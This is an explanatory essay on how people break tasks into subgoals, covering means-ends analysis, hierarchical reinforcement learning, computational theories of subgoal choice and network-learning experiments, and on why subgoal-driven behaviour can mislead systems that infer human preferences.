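# How people break tasks into subgoals: the evidence from cognitive science and its use in learning human preferences

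## Subgoals, hierarchical plans and inferring what people want

A subgoal is an intermediate state or outcome that a person aims at on the way to a further goal. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* gives the example of someone who wants pasta, who first has to boil water, and to do that has to turn on the stove. Cognitive scientists call dividing a task into such parts task decomposition. A person making a hierarchical plan first picks subgoals and then picks the actions that reach each one. Subgoals also matter to computer scientists who build value learners, which are systems that infer what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback, because someone pursuing a subgoal can look exactly like someone pursuing a thing they value.

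A woman leaves work with a letter to post and walks to the post office by way of a café she knows well. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same example. She rarely goes straight from work to the post office, so she would have to work out a direct route. She already knows the way to the café, and the rest is easy from there. The detour adds a little walking but requires less thought. A stranger across the street, who sees only a person going to a café and then to a post office, might well conclude that she likes the café, or might guess that she walks that way every day and did so again out of habit.

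The café has a different role in each explanation. If it is a planning device, it matters only because it splits one hard route-finding problem into two easy ones. She takes the detour to reduce the time or mental computation needed to find a plan, and she would drop it if a friend handed her a map with the shorter route drawn on it. If the café is part of a stored routine, she is carrying out a familiar sequence as a unit, and she might keep passing the café for weeks after a shorter street opened. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, discuss an account of habit along these lines, in which a goal-directed process selects a whole sequence of actions rather than each action in it. If the café is rewarding in itself, she would go there even with no letter in her bag.

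Different evidence bears on each role. We can learn about subgoals as planning devices from which intermediate places people choose and whether their choices change when thinking becomes easier. Slips reveal stored routines, as when the cook in *Chunking of Control* sets out to make scrambled eggs but reaches for the cheese out of habit. Reward is harder to identify from choices alone, so researchers need cases where the subgoal no longer helps people reach their goal, or brain recordings as people approach the subgoal. A subgoal can also have more than one role. A café that began as a convenient landmark can become a habitual stop, and people may also come to enjoy its coffee.

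### From chains of movements to plans

Early theories treated sequential movement as a chain in which sensory feedback from each movement triggered the next. Karl Lashley argued against this idea in a 1951 paper on serial order. *A Dynamical Model of Hierarchical Selection and Coordination in Speech Planning* summarises his argument: people can recombine the same units freely, associations can form between units that are not neighbours, and people make errors of order. If each word in a sentence merely triggered the next, it would be hard to explain how the same word could have different successors on different occasions, or why speakers sometimes say a word too early. Lashley proposed that a central plan organises the units hierarchically and excites them before their turn comes.

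Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, replaced the reflex with a loop they called test-operate-test-exit. The usual example, which TECFA's *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* repeats, is hammering a nail. The person checks whether the nail is flush, hits it if it sticks up, checks again, and stops when it is flush. The book's opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, describes a person who decides, while brushing their teeth, to answer a neglected pile of letters after lunch. Looking up a fact, addressing the envelope and finding a stamp can wait until then. On this view, a plan for the day needs little more than the names of its activities.

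The classic account of how new subgoals arise is means-ends analysis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in a 1972 book. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) sets out the procedure. The problem solver looks for the largest difference between the present state and the goal, then for an operator (an action that turns one state into another) that would remove it. If something prevents the operator from applying, removing that obstacle becomes a subgoal, and the search starts again from there. In Newell and Simon's example, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. He needs the car, but the car needs a battery, he has to get the battery from a repair shop, and he has to telephone the shop. He ends up looking for a telephone, which he wants only as a means of getting his son to school.

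In *Human Problem Solving*, an article drawn from the last chapter of their book, Simon and Newell link such methods to the limits of the mind. People carry out essentially one process at a time and can hold only a few symbols in short-term memory, so they have to search selectively. The Logic Theorist, Simon and Newell's early program for proving theorems, also searched selectively. Its search trees typically had about 50 branches, whereas the number of possibilities in a brute-force search would have been hundreds or thousands of digits long.

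In *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations*, Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009) combined this tradition with hierarchical reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which an agent learns from reward and can choose whole routines as well as single actions. Psychology already had theories with reusable routines, notably the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R. Reinforcement learning added a single objective, maximising reward, which gives a precise way to judge whether one hierarchy is better than another. The older architectures dealt better with limits on mental capacity. The reinforcement-learning models of 2009 did not address those limits, which later became central to resource-rational theories about making the best use of limited mental resources.

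### Reward, value and options

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the reward for each move. For the woman with the letter, the state is where she is and an action is a turn at a corner. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward she can expect from there onwards, where a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count.

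Reward and value are easy to confuse. Suppose posting the letter has a reward of 10, everything else has a reward of zero, γ is 0.9, and the walk takes two steps, from work to the café and from the café to the post office. Being at the café then has a value of 10, even though its reward is zero, because the next step brings the reward for posting the letter. Being at work has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

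Learning runs on the reward prediction error, the gap between what the agent now has or expects and what it expected a moment earlier:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s the state the agent left and s′ the state it reached. On an ordinary day her first step gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so there is nothing to learn. If she reaches the café and sees that roadworks ahead have cut the café's value to 6, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 9 = −3.6. The error is negative because her prospects have worsened, even though she has lost no reward yet. A learning agent uses the error to correct its estimate of the earlier state's value and to make the action it took there more or less likely.

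A flat model describes a person who chooses single actions. Hierarchical models add options, which are stored routines that the agent chooses as a unit. In the standard formulation, an option has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. "Go to the café" can start anywhere in the streets the person knows, prescribes a turn at each corner, and stops at the café door. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (Botvinick and Weinstein, 2014) contrasts a flat agent that picks between pressing a key and clicking a mouse with a hierarchical agent that can also pick "log in to email account". A planner can link two options if one ends where the other can begin (*Discovering Temporal Structure*, 2025).

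In Botvinick and Weinstein's illustration, a path that takes seven separate choices takes only two once the agent has suitable options. Planning gets easier still if the agent also knows where each option ends, how long it takes and how much reward comes along the way. Their example is buying cinema tickets online, with a 95% chance of getting the tickets, a 3% chance that the show has sold out and a 2% chance that the website hangs. A planner that knows this can consider the outcomes without thinking through each click. It can also plan backwards. For example, a person who wants to eat at a cash-only restaurant and has an empty wallet sees at once that they must stop at a cash machine first.

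An agent also has to learn the policy inside an option. Programs commonly do this with pseudo-reward, an internal reward signal for reaching the subgoal, separate from the reward for the final goal. Pseudo-reward counts only while the option is running. If the woman feels some satisfaction on reaching the café because her errand is half done, that feeling resembles pseudo-reward, and it gives her no reason to go there on a day when she has no letter. Brain recordings are needed to test whether human brains produce such a signal.

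Options can lead an agent to take a longer path than necessary, as Botvinick and colleagues showed in a simulation. Agents had to cross four rooms connected by doorways, and the researchers opened a new passageway that made a shortcut. An agent that could only take single steps came to use the passageway in 79% of episodes and needed 9.73 steps on average. An agent that also had stored routines for reaching the doorways never used the passageway by the end of training, and needed 11.79 steps. Both agents had the same reward at the goal, and their paths differed only because of their option sets, the options available to each when choosing what to do. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the second agent's longer path that it liked doorways.

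### Working back from behaviour to reward

Reward inference, which computer scientists also call inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two motives for it in 2000, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to find reward functions from which to build capable artificial agents. People seem to do something similar when they watch each other. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) modelled an observer who assumes that others act more or less rationally towards their goals and infers those goals from their actions.

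The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last factor is the observer's prior belief. The factor before it asks how likely the behaviour would be if the person had that reward function, and nobody can answer without a model of how the person chooses. The usual model is the Boltzmann choice rule, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes as standard, including for systems that learn from people's comparisons of AI outputs:

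P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better action.

Suppose the direct walk takes 10 minutes, the café route takes 12, and each minute counts as a reward of −1. At β = 0 the woman picks at random, at β = 0.5 she takes the café route 27% of the time, and at β = 2 she takes it less than 2% of the time.

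*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the rule as the distribution that assumes least about a person beyond a given level of expected reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the rule obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the ratio between the probabilities of two actions never depends on what else is available. (*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists this among the principles the rule violates, which looks like a mistake, since no third action appears in the ratio.) This property is awkward because it makes predictions depend on how the observer divides up a person's actions. If the observer counts the café route twice, once for each side of the street, the predicted chance that she passes the café rises from 27% to 42%. Stored routines also change how her actions are divided up.

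The parameter β also measures little except noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the rule captures a failure to maximise reward and does not model learning. A detour that a person takes to save thought isn't noise either, because she may take it every time.

Suppose the observer sees her take the café route and considers two explanations, equally likely at the start. Either she cares nothing for the café, or a visit is worth four minutes of walking to her. With β at 0.5, the café route has a probability of 27% under the first explanation and 73% under the second. After one such walk, the observer is 73% confident that she likes the café, and after three, 95%. An observer who assumed β = 2 would be 98% confident after a single walk, and badly wrong if she doesn't in fact care for the café. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*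 (2022) proves more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

A third possible explanation is that she is indifferent to the café, but working out the direct route takes her as much effort as four minutes of walking. The direct route is then equivalent to 14 minutes of walking and the café route to 12, which again gives the café route a probability of 73%. If the observer starts with equal odds on all three explanations, three walks leave about 49% on liking, 49% on planning effort and 2% on neither. More walks would not separate liking from planning effort, since both predict the same behaviour on this errand. Habit is a worse problem for the observer, because if the café route is the only one that comes to her mind, she would take it whatever the café was worth to her, and the walk carries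 no information about its worth.

It would help the observer to watch her on a day when she has no letter to post, or on a day when she has a map. The observer could also use outside knowledge of which routes are hard to work out and which landmarks make them easier, provided that someone can state this without first looking at where she went.

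## Theories of which subgoals make a task easier

Suppose a problem offers three choices at every step and the goal is eight steps away. Someone who tries every sequence must check 3^8 = 6,561 endpoints. If they already know a place halfway along a good route, they can search four steps to reach it and four more from there, checking 3^4 + 3^4 = 162 endpoints. The two short searches check far fewer endpoints than the long one because the number of endpoints triples with each step.

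The saving depends on already knowing the halfway place. A person who tried 41 candidates in turn would look at 41 × 162 = 6,642 endpoints, more than with no subgoal at all. A badly chosen subgoal can also slow learning. Alec Solway and colleagues, in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), simulated agents learning to cross a set of rooms. An agent with stored routines for reaching the doorways found the shortest path much sooner than an agent with no stored routines, while one with routines for reaching certain corners took much longer.

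Some ways of searching gain nothing even from a good subgoal. A random walk moves to a random neighbouring place, again and again, until it happens to hit the target. Write H(s, g) for the average number of steps this takes from s to g. Correa and colleagues point out that for any subgoal z,

H(s, z) + H(z, g) ≥ H(s, g)

The two sides are equal only if every route from s to g runs through z. Otherwise the walker may reach g before z, and requiring it to visit z first only delays its arrival.

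Cognitive scientists have proposed four main theories of which subgoals are worth having. These theories predict subgoals from a map and a list of likely errands, so they could help an observer tell whether someone chose a subgoal because it makes planning easier or because they like it.

### Two triangles and a place between them

A network of seven places, A to G, is small enough to work through by hand. A, B and C are all linked to one another, and so are E, F and G. D connects the two triangles through one link to C and one to E. There are 21 pairs of places, or 42 trips if we count both directions.

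The oldest idea is that people pick bottleneck states, which are often identified by their betweenness centrality. This is the share of shortest paths between two states that pass through a given state, averaged over all pairs. D lies on the shortest paths between 9 pairs of other states, because every path from the three states on the left to the three on the right passes through it. C lies on those between 8 pairs (A or B with D, E, F or G), and so does E. The other four states lie on none, so D has the highest centrality, slightly ahead of C and E.

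Degree centrality is simpler because it only counts links. C and E have three links each, and every other place, including D, has two. So the two measures disagree even in this example, and neither comes with a reason why a person should care about it. Each of the four theories provides a reason by specifying something that good subgoals optimise.

### The shortest description

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* defines the best hierarchy as the one that makes the solutions to a whole set of tasks quickest to discover. The theory divides the network into connected regions. Each region has a routine for every exit, and the traveller can reuse these routines on any trip.

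The calculation asks how probable the best routes would be if someone filled in all the traveller's choices at random:

P(best routes | division) = Π 1/kᵢ

Here i runs over the steps of all the best routes, and kᵢ is the number of alternatives at a step where the traveller has to specify a new choice. If an existing routine already covers the step, kᵢ is 1. Taking logarithms gives a description length of Σ log₂ kᵢ bits. The division with the highest probability also has the shortest description, and it minimises the geometric mean of the number of random attempts needed to find a solution. Across four ways of dividing the rooms, that mean ranged from 685 to 65,947 attempts.

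In the two triangles, the trip from A to F takes 5.17 bits: 1 at A, which has two links, 1.58 at C, 1 at D and 1.58 at E. With a routine for leaving the left triangle, the traveller could write down the first part once and reuse it on every trip to D, E, F or G. But the routine also adds an option wherever the traveller can call it, so even the trip from A to B would require a choice among three options instead of two.

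On a network this small, splitting adds more bits through extra alternatives than it saves through reuse. Under the theory's rules, all 42 trips take about 118 bits if the network stays whole and about 126 bits if it is split next to D. Strictly applied, the theory therefore yields no subgoals here. Probably for this reason, Correa and colleagues had to exclude trivial divisions when they applied it to networks of eight places. They required at least two regions, each with at least one place that does not touch another region. In the two triangles, only two divisions meet that requirement, {A, B, C} with {D, E, F, G} and {A, B, C, D} with {E, F, G}, and they tie by symmetry.

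Either way, the theory gives only a border between regions, and choosing a subgoal requires another rule. A traveller crossing from C to D could aim for C, the last place in the old region, or D, the first place in the new one. Correa and colleagues gave equal weight to every place on a border, so C and D are equally weighted as subgoals under the first division, and D and E under the second.

Under this theory, working out how to divide the network also requires first knowing the best routes, which the division is meant to help people find. Solway and colleagues recognized this and denied that people do the calculation. They offered it as a standard for judging the divisions people reach by other means.

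### Hidden regions

Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, also divide the network into regions, but in their theory a person infers the division. The person assumes that the world has hidden regions and works out which ones would best explain the links they have seen.

They argue for regions because planning without them scales badly. A flat search of a billion locations takes time and memory on the order of a billion units. With a good hierarchy nine levels deep, a planner needs about 19 units to work out its next few moves, because it plans coarsely at the top and fills in detail only for the region it is in. However, it keeps only one link, called a bridge, between each pair of neighbouring regions, so it will take a detour over the bridge even where a direct link exists.

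The inference runs on a story about how the network came to be. First, places fall into regions by a rule called the Chinese restaurant process. Each new place joins an existing region with a probability proportional to the region's size, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a constant α. Links then appear at random:

P(link | same region) = p

P(link | different regions, not a bridge) = pq

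Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, so links are denser inside regions than across them. Bridges always exist. Bayes' rule then turns the story around:

P(regions | links, trips, rewards) ∝ P(rewards | regions) × P(trips | regions, links) × P(links | regions) × P(regions)

Each triangle is densely linked, so its places probably belong in one region, while D can join either triangle or form its own region. Tomov and colleagues choose subgoals from the places at the ends of bridges between regions. D is at the end of a bridge in all three divisions, while C and E are each at the end of a bridge in only two. Someone who is unsure which division is right should therefore favour D.

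This theory is unusual in including terms for trips and rewards. The trips term assumes that people mostly travel within a region, so a traveller who went from C to E every day would tend to put the two in the same region, regardless of the links. The rewards term assumes that places in the same region have similar rewards. Tomov and colleagues concede that rewards should not matter if planning were the only concern. If they are right about how people group places, an observer can't fully predict someone's subgoals from a map, because the subgoals depend partly on the rewards that the observer is trying to infer.

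### Subgoals as guesses

Domenico Maisto, Giovanni Pezzulo and their colleagues treat planning as probabilistic inference. The planner assumes that the goal has been reached and infers which intermediate states and actions would make that likely. According to *A space of goals*, planners in the first version of the theory, from 2015, choose subgoals that minimise Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

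Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo (2016), in *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, give each state a prior probability of being a useful subgoal:

P(s is a subgoal) ∝ Σᵢ Σⱼ 2^(−Lᵢⱼ)

The index i runs over starting states and j over policies. Lᵢⱼ is the length of the program that policy j follows from state i to s, roughly the number of moves. A policy that never reaches s adds nothing to its score. A state scores highly if many policies reach it quickly from many starting states.

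The planner draws candidate subgoals from this prior. It chooses the next one based on how probable the candidate is after the current subgoal and how probable the final goal is after the candidate. It makes many such attempts in parallel, and the sequence of subgoals with the most votes becomes the plan.

In the two triangles, the prior ranks C and E highest and D lowest. Policies chosen at random often lead from A or B to C, either directly or through the other, but reaching D takes one more correct choice. The prior also ranks bottlenecks low in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the six bottleneck states each have a prior of 0.0355, and only the three states with all the disks on one rod score lower. The six states one move away from those three each have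 a prior of 0.0465.

This makes a bottleneck an unlikely subgoal, whereas the other theories make it a likely one. Yet Donnarumma and colleagues' account and *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* both predict that people will prefer a route through fewer bottlenecks. In the first, planners rarely sample bottlenecks as subgoals, so routes through them are less probable. In the second, each region boundary adds a subgoal that the person has to keep in memory. An experiment that only counts bottlenecks along people's routes can't distinguish the two accounts.

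### Adding up the cost of search

Correa and colleagues put planning cost directly into the quantity to be optimised. Their theory is resource-rational, and it has three nested levels.

At the lowest level, the woman with the letter works out individual moves, such as which way to turn to reach the café. A search algorithm does this, and its result has a value:

R_Alg(s, z) = Σ P_Alg(π, t | s, z) × [R(π) − t]  (1)

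She is at s and aiming for subgoal z. Here π is a plan, meaning a sequence of places from s to z, and t is the time the search takes. P_Alg(π, t | s, z) is the probability that the algorithm returns plan π after time t, and the sum runs over all plans and times. R(π) is minus the length of the plan, so equation 1 gives minus the average of plan length plus search time. It gives one move and one unit of search time equal weight, which is convenient but may not hold for a real person.

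At the middle level she chooses a sequence of subgoals:

V(s; g, Z) = max over z in Z or z = g of [R_Alg(s, z) + V(z; g, Z)]  (2)

Z is her set of possible subgoals and g is the final goal, here the post office. V(s; g, Z) is the value of the best plan from s, which is zero once she reaches g. She compares heading straight for the goal, which is always allowed, with going to each subgoal and continuing from there.

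The top level picks the set of subgoals itself:

V(Z) = Σ p(s₀, g) × V(s₀; g, Z)  (3)

Here p(s₀, g) is the probability that she will have to get from s₀ to g. The best set is the one with the highest V(Z). She uses the same set for all her errands, so a café that helps with one rare trip is worth less than a square that helps with many.

Which subgoals make a task easier depends on the search algorithm. Breadth-first search visits all the places one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on, and never visits a place twice. Iterative deepening follows each route for one step, then starts again and follows each for two steps, then three, and so on. It repeats a lot of work but stores only the current route, whereas breadth-first search stores every place it has visited. Correa and colleagues compare iterative deepening to "progressive deepening", a strategy that Adriaan de Groot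 described in chess players.

The trip from A to G, for example, is four moves long. The counts below include every look at a place, including the start, and are averaged over the order in which the search tries the links. Iterative deepening needs 25 looks to find G directly, 7.5 to find D from A, and 8 to find G from D. The value of going direct is therefore −4 − 25 = −29, and the value of going by way of D is (−2 − 7.5) + (−2 − 8) = −19.5, so equation 2 selects D. Breadth-first search needs 6.5 looks to find G directly and 4 + 5.5 = 9.5 by way of D. The subgoal doesn't help here because the search from D looks again at places on the left that the search from A had already covered.

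Repeating this for all 42 trips, each equally likely, gives the average cost per trip in moves plus looks:

| Search algorithm | No subgoal | Subgoal C (or E) | Subgoal D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative deepening | 13.0 | 11.2 | 9.9 |
| Breadth-first search | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Random walk | 29.5 | 44.2 | 39.6 |

In the bottom row, Correa and colleagues require the random walker to visit the subgoal on every trip, because it would otherwise have no reason to use one. Breadth-first search takes the least work throughout the table, which doesn't count memory use. In this network, the subgoal helps only the searcher who saves memory by repeating work.

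Breadth-first search does benefit from subgoals in more open spaces. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) tested an earlier version of the theory on a grid. One well-placed subgoal cut the number of squares that breadth-first search visited from 49 to 26. With A*, a search that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to look at promising squares first, the number fell from 28 to 13.

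The search algorithm can also change which subgoals are best. With three subgoals in the Tower of Hanoi, breadth-first search did best with one bottleneck state and two states near it, while A* did best with three bottleneck states spread evenly across the puzzle. Correa and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the theory harder to test, because there are many possible search algorithms and a poor prediction may only mean that the researcher assumed the wrong one.

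### Comparing the theories on 11,117 networks

Most comparisons between these theories have used a few hand-picked networks. One popular choice has ten places in two tight clusters of five, with a single link joining the clusters. Nearly every theory ranks the two ends of that link as the best subgoals, so seeing people choose them doesn't help distinguish the theories. The 2020 version of the planning-cost theory was an exception, because with breadth-first search no subgoal helped on that network. The two triangles are not a much better test, since betweenness, the hidden-region theory and iterative deepening all favour D.

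Correa and colleagues therefore compared the theories on all 11,117 connected networks of eight places. For each network, they scored every place as a subgoal under each theory, then correlated the scores of each pair of theories across the eight places. They averaged each pair's correlations over the networks. They left out any network where a theory gave every place the same score, as breadth-first search does in the two triangles, because the correlation is then undefined.

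Betweenness and the planning-cost theory with iterative deepening agreed closely, though Correa and colleagues knew of no proof that they must. Degree centrality agreed closely with the planning-cost theory for a random walk, and both agreed moderately with QCut, a method that cuts a network in two where the links are sparse. The description-length theory, the hidden-region theory and the planning-cost theory with breadth-first search each agreed little with any other theory. Correa and colleagues did not include the theory of Donnarumma and colleagues in this comparison.

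These are averages, and a single network can show the opposite pattern. In the two triangles, the random walk does less badly with D than with C or E, even though C and E have more links.

The two theories based on regions do worst when a bottleneck is a state rather than a link between states. Correa and colleagues give the example of a lopsided network with a single bottleneck state. The hidden-region theory favours the division that cuts the fewest links, which in this network can leave the bottleneck state away from any border. In another network, with no obvious clusters, the same theory spreads its predictions over many states, whereas betweenness and iterative deepening both favour two states from which any other is at most two steps away.

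Some of this disagreement may come from the step that turns a border into a subgoal. The region theories don't specify that step, so Correa and colleagues had to fill it in, and their comparison tests each theory together with a particular way of deriving subgoals from it. The comparison still shows that researchers who want to know how people choose subgoals need networks without a clear bottleneck, which Correa and colleagues used in their later experiment.

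### The cost of choosing a subgoal

An objection to all four theories is that finding the best subgoal seems to take more thought than the subgoal saves. Filling in the iterative-deepening row of the table requires running all 42 searches, which takes about 453 looks. D then saves about three looks per trip, so it takes roughly 150 trips to make up for the looks spent choosing it. Worse, a traveller who has run all 42 searches already knows the best route for every trip, and has nothing left to plan unless they forget.

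Larger problems make this worse. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) studied how to find the smallest set of options that lets a standard planning algorithm finish within a given number of passes. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof uses the set-cover problem, where the task is to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Each option corresponds to a set, and the items it covers are the states it brings close enough to the goal.

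Jinnai and colleagues devised approximate methods that find a good set of options, rather than the best one, in reasonable time, but these methods still take more computation than solving the original task. Choosing one set for many tasks is also NP-hard. They also assumed that the agent already knew how each option would turn out; without that knowledge, it would need even more computation. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow. A person choosing among five or six landmarks on the way to the post office could simply compare them.

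The usual reply is that people use an easy approximation, and the two-triangle example shows why this could work. Counting links takes almost no effort, but it leads people to choose C or E, which is the wrong choice for iterative deepening. Even so, C lowers the average amount of search from 13.0 to 11.2, which is well over half of what D would save.

Calculating betweenness exactly takes a lot of computation, since it requires the shortest paths between all pairs of places, but it is easy to estimate. Correa and colleagues note that a person could keep track of which places they pass through. If their trips are a fair sample and they take good routes, the places they pass most often will have high betweenness. Counting starts and goals, a traveller visits D on 30 of the 42 trips in the two triangles and C on 28. They might need many trips to notice the difference, but choosing C instead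 of D as a subgoal would be only slightly worse.

In two of the other theories, some of the computation happens before planning. Tomov and colleagues suppose that people work out regions slowly, over years, and use them when they have to plan quickly. Donnarumma and colleagues calculate their prior once for each environment and then reuse it. In earlier work, they also found that a sample of 100,000 policies gave a consistent approximation, although the three-disk Tower of Hanoi has about 2 × 10^12 policies.

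Which shortcut people use is still unknown. In the experiment by Correa and colleagues, betweenness predicted people's choices better than a plain count of their visits did, so the simplest version of the memory strategy is probably wrong. If people chose subgoals by exact calculation, an observer could predict those subgoals from a map and a list of likely errands. But if people rely on memories of past trips, two people with the same map and upcoming errands can have different subgoals, and the observer also needs to know where each of them has been.

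## Experiments in which people learn a network and choose subgoals in it

To test which of these theories describes people, psychologists teach volunteers a made-up network of places. A small picture, assigned at random, represents each place, so nobody can rely on knowledge of a real town. Volunteers learn the links by moving from place to place or by watching pictures appear in an order that follows the links. The researcher then asks which places they would go through on a trip, or observes their routes.

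People can learn such networks without seeing a map. In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex* (2026), 28 volunteers saw only pairs of neighbouring pictures. By the end of the first day with a network, they judged far better than chance whether one picture could come between two others.

### Breaks in a stream of pictures

In *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure* (2013), Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues grouped 15 abstract pictures into three clusters of five. Each picture was linked to four others, and in a random sequence each of those four was equally likely to come next. A move to another cluster was therefore no harder to predict than a move within one. Thirty people watched the sequence and pressed a key whenever they felt a natural break. They pressed more often when the sequence crossed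 from one cluster to another.

A random sequence tends to stay in a cluster for a while, repeating the same few pictures, so a crossing could feel like a break just because it brings pictures that people haven't seen recently. Schapiro and colleagues also used sequences that showed every picture exactly once, and people still noticed the crossings. *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries* (2024) used a similar design with 32 people and recorded electrical activity at the scalp. Activity patterns for two pictures from the same cluster had an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.29 for two pictures on either side of a learned boundary.

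These experiments are good evidence that people learn clusters without being told about them. But participants weren't trying to reach a destination, so the experiments don't show whether people use clusters to plan. People could notice a cluster and still plan their trips one step at a time.

### Where to put a bus stop

The four experiments in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* gave people destinations to reach. In the first, 40 people learned the layout of a town of ten places, a commonly used network with two clusters of five joined by a single link. The program highlighted one place at a time, and the participant had to pick out its three neighbours. After 40 to 55 minutes, participants were told that they would make deliveries between random places and be paid for taking short routes. Before starting the deliveries, they had to choose where to put a bus stop, which they could reach in one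 step from anywhere in town.

After adjustment for chance, people chose the two ends of the joining link 4.4 times as often as the other places. This works out to about half of all first choices, compared with 20% for random guessing.

People clearly learned something about the layout, but a good bus stop isn't quite the same as a good subgoal. The best site for a bus stop is the place with the shortest average distance to all the others. In this town, the two ends of the link average 1.9 steps from the other places and everywhere else averages 2.3 or 2.9, so someone who always planned one step at a time would also choose one of those ends.

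Solway and colleagues also worried that the question might prompt people to think about the town in an unusual way, so their next two experiments did not mention bus stops. Ten people learned a town of 19 places in which one central place joined two halves, and this time they regularly saw a map. On some trials they had to name any one place on the shortest route between two others. When the route ran from one half to the other, they mostly named the central place. However, the central place is on every such route and people got feedback after each trial, so they may simply have learned that it was always a correct answer. When they had to mark every place on the route, in any order, they still tended to mark the central place first, which is somewhat better evidence that they thought of it first.

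In the third experiment, 21 people answered yes-or-no questions about whether a trip would take them through a given place. They answered correctly 98% of the time, and they answered questions about the central place faster than questions about one of its neighbours. How often each place came up in the questions did not explain the difference in speed.

The last experiment used the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one crossing one border between regions and the other crossing two. Of 35 people, 17 mostly took the solution with one border, 7 mostly took the one with two, and 11 had no preference. If the 24 people with a preference had been choosing at random, a split at least this uneven would come up about 6% of the time, so I treat this result as suggestive.

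All of these networks had an obvious bottleneck, and all of the volunteers came from in or around one university.

### Regions made by errands and rewards

Tomov and colleagues used a network with no bottleneck, a ring of ten subway stations. In their first experiment, 87 people recruited online each made 80 practice trips: 20 from station 1 to 3, 20 from 4 to 6, 20 from 10 to 7, and 20 between random stations. If people group stations that belong to the same trips, this practice should lead them to divide the ring into three regions: stations 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10.

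The test was a trip from station 6 to station 1, which takes five steps in either direction. The route through station 5 crosses one border between regions, while the route through station 7 crosses two. Of the 87 people, 58 (67%) set off towards station 5.

Removing station 10 made the route through station 7 a step shorter, but 53 of 78 people (68%) with the same kind of practice still set off the longer way. People who had practised only random trips did not reliably find the shorter way either, so it was unclear how well participants knew the ring. Tomov and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the whole map on screen. Far fewer people then went the longer way, but 44% of those whose practice favoured it still did, compared with about 24% of those who had practised random trips. Practice designed to favour the shorter way made no detectable difference with or without the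 map.

A simpler explanation is that people had often moved from station 5 to station 6 in practice and recalled that link in reverse. To test this, Tomov and colleagues gave 127 people practice trips that put fewer borders on the route through station 7, without making the link between stations 6 and 7 more familiar than the one between 5 and 6. By the end of this practice, 59% set off towards station 7, a borderline statistically significant result. When practice then switched to the trips from the first experiment, choices shifted back towards station 5.

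Two further experiments tested whether rewards can define regions. In one, 32 students looked at a drawing of connected gold mines and learned that one mine had just produced twice the usual amount. When asked which of two other mines to dig in next, 24 chose the one in the same cluster as the rich mine. Pudhiyidath, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Representations of temporal community structure in hippocampus and precuneus predict inductive reasoning*, similarly found that volunteers who had learned clusters from a sequence of objects tended to infer that objects from the same cluster shared the same properties.

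In the other experiment, 174 people travelled around a ring of ten mines, with the map visible. The mines formed three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10), and all the mines in a group always offered the same number of points. The numbers changed from time to time, so no group stayed more valuable than the others. On the test trip from mine 6 to mine 1, 102 people (59%) took the route that crossed fewer borders between groups. An observer might conclude that they liked the mines on that route, although people earned points only at the mine where they stopped.

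With 174 people, the true share could plausibly be from 51% to 66%. The screen also showed the points inside each mine, so people may have grouped mines because they looked alike, and might have done the same if the numbers had not stood for rewards. In this experiment, as in most of the others by Tomov and colleagues, the main result rests on one choice per person.

### Thirty random networks

To get networks on which the theories disagree, Correa and colleagues drew 30 at random from the 1,676 eight-place networks that had at least ten trips of three or more steps. Of the 952 people who completed the experiment online, they excluded 146 who had taken too many unnecessary steps. The results therefore describe the remaining 806, who learned their network reasonably well. Between 21 and 30 of them learned each network.

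The eight places appeared as icons around a circle in random order, so two icons could be side by side on screen but far apart in the network. During a trip, people saw only the links from their current place, but after every four trips they could look at all the links. In the second half of practice, they took a shortest route on 79% of the longer trips, up from 70% in the first half.

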